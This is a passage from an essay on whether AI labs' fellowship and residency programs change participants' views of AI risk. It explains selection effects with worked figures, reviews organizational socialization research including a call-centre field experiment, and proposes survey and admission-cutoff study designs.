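When a program ends, managers choose whom to keep. They may favour people who fit in, and a newcomer who often questions the team's purpose may seem harder to work with. Participants who have come to dislike the company can also turn down an offer or make it clear beforehand that they don't want one.

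Events outside the program affect everyone in the field. A fellow who became more afraid of AI in 2026 may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, and a rejected applicant who read the same news may have become just as afraid. A fellow's results can also persuade the company to change its position.

### A hundred fellows who never change their minds

Selection alone can make the fellows who join a company more favourable to working there than their cohort as a whole. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows favour working at the company when they arrive, and nobody's opinion ever changes. If 25 of those 50 eventually join, along with 10 of the other 50, about 71% of those who join favour working there, compared with 50% of the cohort.

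| | Favoured the company on entry | Did not | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 fellows | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The 35 who joined | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| The 65 who did not | 25 | 40 | 38% |

A journalist who interviewed only the new employees would find that 71% favoured the company. The figure was 50% among all fellows and 38% among those who went elsewhere. These differences arose entirely because fellows who favoured the company were more likely to join it, although they look like the result of persuasion. Half of the fellows in favour joined, compared with 20% of the rest.

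Admission can have the same effect earlier. If 300 of 1,000 applicants favour the company, and the company admits 50 of them and 50 of the other 700, the share in favour rises from 30% of applicants to 50% of fellows. That share then rises to 71% among employees, again without anyone changing their mind.

Real persuasion could produce the same final figure. Suppose the company hires purely on programming ability, which is unrelated to opinions. About 18 of its 35 hires would then be in favour on entry. If the program persuaded seven of the other 17, the final count would be 25 of 35, or 71% again. Only a record of what each person thought at the start could distinguish the two cases.

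The average for all fellows can also hide changes in individual views. If 100 fellows are evenly split, and ten come to like the company while ten others turn against it, the share in favour stays at 50% even though 20 fellows changed their minds. Researchers therefore need to follow individuals, including those who leave.

### Why public statements are a poor substitute

At a recruitment event, the company picks the speakers, usually from the participants it kept on. This makes participants look more satisfied than they were as a group, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how much they changed. A speaker who wants to impress colleagues may prefer to say they always believed in the mission, which would hide any change in their views.

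People who resign in public, unlike those who give recruitment talks, have an incentive to emphasise what changed, because they need to explain why they are leaving now after staying for years. Comparing recruitment talks with resignation letters could therefore suggest that programs don't change people's views but later employment does, even if both had the same effect.

An employee who became worried after seeing tests of an unreleased model may be unable to mention the tests because they are confidential, and may instead cite a public event that alarmed them less. Public events then get some of the credit that belongs to experience inside the company.

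After something happens, people also tend to believe they expected it all along, so they may understate how much their views have changed. Others may exaggerate their earlier doubts because a change of heart makes a better story. Opinions recorded at the time, such as Carlsmith's post from before he joined Anthropic or Guzey's 2024 list of things ChatGPT couldn't do, are much more useful than later recollections.

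### What studies of other newcomers found

Jones predicted that structured, shared entry produces newcomers who accept the job as they find it, and his 1986 study tested this by surveying about 100 MBA graduates in new jobs. Those who reported more structured entry were less inclined to change their roles. The link was stronger among people with little confidence in their own abilities. If the same is true in AI, a program might have more influence on someone who has just switched fields than on someone like Raffel, who arrived with a doctorate in machine learning.

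Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months after they started new jobs, asking separately whether they had tried to change their roles and whether they had succeeded. Graduates who had a structured entry were less likely to report either. But they were also clearer about what their jobs involved, had fewer symptoms of stress and were less likely to intend to quit. An employer could therefore choose structured entry to help new staff and still end up with staff who question less.

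Of the studies discussed here, *The Impact of Socialization on the Role Adjustment of Information Systems Professionals* (King and Sethi, 1998) covers the occupation closest to AI research. King and Sethi surveyed 160 newly hired information systems staff in five cities, and their results matched Jones's prediction for both structured and unstructured entry.

In 2007, Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina combined the results of 30 articles in a meta-analysis, and they too found that structured entry was associated with a custodial orientation. QIC-WD, summarizing this and another 2007 meta-analysis, describes socialization tactics as moderately linked to job satisfaction, commitment and intentions to quit, and modestly linked to performance and actual turnover. The strongest links were for support from experienced colleagues and respect for newcomers' own skills and attitudes. The link was weaker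 for training newcomers apart from regular staff.

These results support Jones, but selection could explain some of them. A company that wants people to follow established methods may both hire people inclined to do so and give them a highly structured start. Ashforth and Saks's first survey came four months into the job, too late to record what the graduates were like when they arrived. Newcomers also described both their entry into the job and their own behaviour, so their general mood could have affected both answers.

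Jones's questionnaire also doesn't distinguish well between giving newcomers freedom and neglecting them. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?*, point out that it treats individualized entry as a lack of structure, with no training, timetable or mentor. But an employer can put a lot of effort into helping newcomers use their own strengths, and Jones's scale counts that support as institutionalized.

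### Newer research on fit and staying

*New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), the most recent broad review, combined 183 samples. Structured entry had correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 with four signs of adjustment: feeling accepted, understanding the job, feeling able to do it, and feeling that one fits the organisation. This means that variation in entry is associated with about 6% to 16% of the variation in each outcome.

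Their analysis did not include role orientation as an outcome. Neither did *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), an earlier meta-analysis of 70 samples, though it did include turnover. Perceived fit is the closest outcome to agreement with an employer. It can improve because newcomers change, because they learn that the organisation already suited them, or because the people who fitted badly have left.

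Perceived fit also correlated only weakly with actually leaving (−0.16). Many people evidently stay in jobs that don't suit them or leave ones that do, so a developer's retention rate is weak evidence of what its employees believe.

Only 12% of the studies Bauer and colleagues reviewed were of engineers, IT staff or other high-tech workers, and 4% were of interns. They had too few studies to compare different employment arrangements, which is a serious gap for safety fellowships, where most participants are not employees.

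### One hour at an Indian call centre

Surveys like these can't establish cause, so Cable, Gino and Staats ran a field experiment at Wipro, an Indian company whose staff answer calls from other companies' customers. New agents there normally start in batches of 15 to 25. The researchers varied one hour of the first day and assigned each batch as a whole to one version.

In the personal version, 96 agents heard a senior leader explain how working at Wipro would let them express themselves. They ranked 15 items by usefulness on a life raft, wrote about times they had been at their best, and drew on this to introduce themselves to their group. Each got two sweatshirts with their own name on them. In the company version, 101 agents heard a leader and a star employee explain why Wipro was outstanding, wrote about what made them proud to work there, and got sweatshirts with the company's name.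 Another 408 had only the usual orientation.

About seven months after the experiment began, turnover was 47% higher with the usual orientation and 27% higher with the company version than with the personal version. Given overall turnover of 55%, these differences imply that about 40% of agents left after the personal version, 51% after the company version and 59% after the usual orientation. In the one customer account with satisfaction data, customers rated agents who had the personal version about ten percentage points higher than those who had the usual orientation.

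These are large effects for one hour, and they may be overstated. With batches of 15 to 25, the 96 agents in the personal version came from only about four to six groups, so one unusually good trainer or friendly batch could have affected the results. Those agents also had more work experience on average, and experienced agents were less likely to leave. Cable and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the difference in experience suggests that the groups were not equivalent at the start.

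The paper also reports a laboratory experiment with 175 students, which deserves less weight. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the origins of their data, Cable and Staats both said that Gino was involved in collecting the laboratory data and that they never had access to the raw files. They said she was not involved in collecting the Wipro data. Cable wrote in 2023 that they still had the field data and had reproduced the results, but could not share the data because of an agreement with the company. The website does not check the answers it posts.

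Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, described evidence that someone had altered many values in another study Gino co-wrote, in ways that supported the study's hypothesis. Gino has denied wrongdoing. The Wipro results don't depend on data she collected, but outsiders can't check them.

If the results are right, they count against treating staying as a sign of persuasion. The agents who heard most about Wipro's merits left more often than those who talked about themselves. An AI company could likewise keep many of its residents by giving them interesting work and respecting their skills, without changing what they think about AI.

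Other experiments also show that employers can affect retention. Across 83 field experiments in workplaces, universities and the military, newcomers who went through a socialization program had 1.46 times the odds of staying. If half would have stayed anyway, a program would raise the share to about 59%.

| Study | Newcomers | Measured role orientation? | Measured staying or leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
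| Jones | About 100 MBA graduates | Yes | Intentions only |
| Ashforth and Saks | Business school graduates | Yes, as attempted and actual changes to the role | Intentions only |
| King and Sethi | 160 information systems staff | Yes | Not among the main results |
| Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina | 30 articles on various occupations | Yes | Intentions |
| Bauer and colleagues | 183 samples from various occupations | No | Yes |
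| Cable and colleagues | 605 call-centre agents | No | Yes |

The findings on role orientation probably apply in part to AI researchers, since King and Sethi found the same pattern in technical staff. But where new methods are part of the job, as at Google Brain, even a resident who conforms could score as innovative on such questionnaires. None of these studies tested whether newcomers adopt their employer's position on a disputed public question, such as whether to build a dangerous technology, so they are little help in judging whether a fellowship changes someone's estimate of AI risk.

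### Asking people before and after

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asked participants in these programs, even once, about AI risk or the developers. Such a survey would be easy to design. Participants could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, rate how responsibly the company behaves, and say whether they want to work there and what they would do if they thought a project should stop. They would answer the same questions on entry, at the end and a year later, wherever they were working by then.

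Following newcomers for a year is practical. *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (2020) tracked 985 new hires at a large technology company from their first day to the end of their first year, using data from the newcomers, their managers and company records.

AI programs are much smaller, though. With 30 residents, chance alone could move a result of 50% by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Participants may also give safe answers if they think the company will see them, and in a small class a manager could guess who wrote what. An outside organisation would need to collect the answers and publish only totals. Even then, people who left unhappy might not reply.

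A simple before-and-after survey also can't separate the program's effects from those of the news. Anthropic admits several cohorts a year, so it could reduce this problem by surveying current and incoming fellows on the same dates. If both groups became equally worried after a major incident, the fellowship would be an unlikely cause. But incoming fellows have already been interviewed and may have started reading the company's research more closely, so the comparison would miss any influence before the first day.

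### Comparing people near the admission line

Another approach is to compare the lowest-scoring applicants a program admitted with the highest-scoring ones it rejected. If the company ranks everyone by score, people just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar. A gap in their opinions a year later would suggest that admission affected their views.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff works only if the company sticks to its ranking. If a mentor can admit a favourite applicant from below the cutoff, the two groups will differ in ways the scores don't reflect, perhaps including how much they admire the company. Few applicants are close to the cutoff, and with 15 on each side, a difference of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be chance.

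Rejection can also change opinions. Someone who narrowly missed a place may become bitter about the company, which would make the program look more persuasive than it was. Others may join MATS or a similar program and hear many of the same arguments, which would make the original program look less persuasive than it was. A lottery among nearly tied applicants would prevent favouritism but would not solve these problems. The results would also apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants may be more confident and harder to influence.

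### Using OpenAI's change in start dates

Researchers could also compare OpenAI's 2022 class, which started together, with residents who joined under rolling entry in 2024. If a shared start makes people conform, the 2022 class should have been less inclined to question the company's aims. Researchers could ask former residents from both periods, including those who didn't get a job, how often they had challenged a project or its purpose.

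Too much else changed between 2022 and 2024 for a simple comparison to work. OpenAI released ChatGPT, grew rapidly and lost several prominent safety researchers. People who applied after ChatGPT became famous probably differed from earlier applicants. There is also no known survey from 2022, so a study would have to rely on the first class's memory of opinions they held more than four years ago.

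A better version would compare residents who started in the same year. Under rolling entry, some may happen to start in the same month as several others, and some alone. All would join the same company during the same events, and neither they nor OpenAI would usually have chosen the month to influence anyone's opinions. But OpenAI admits only about 30 residents a year, and several might start together because one team is expanding, in which case any similarity between them could come from the team they joined.
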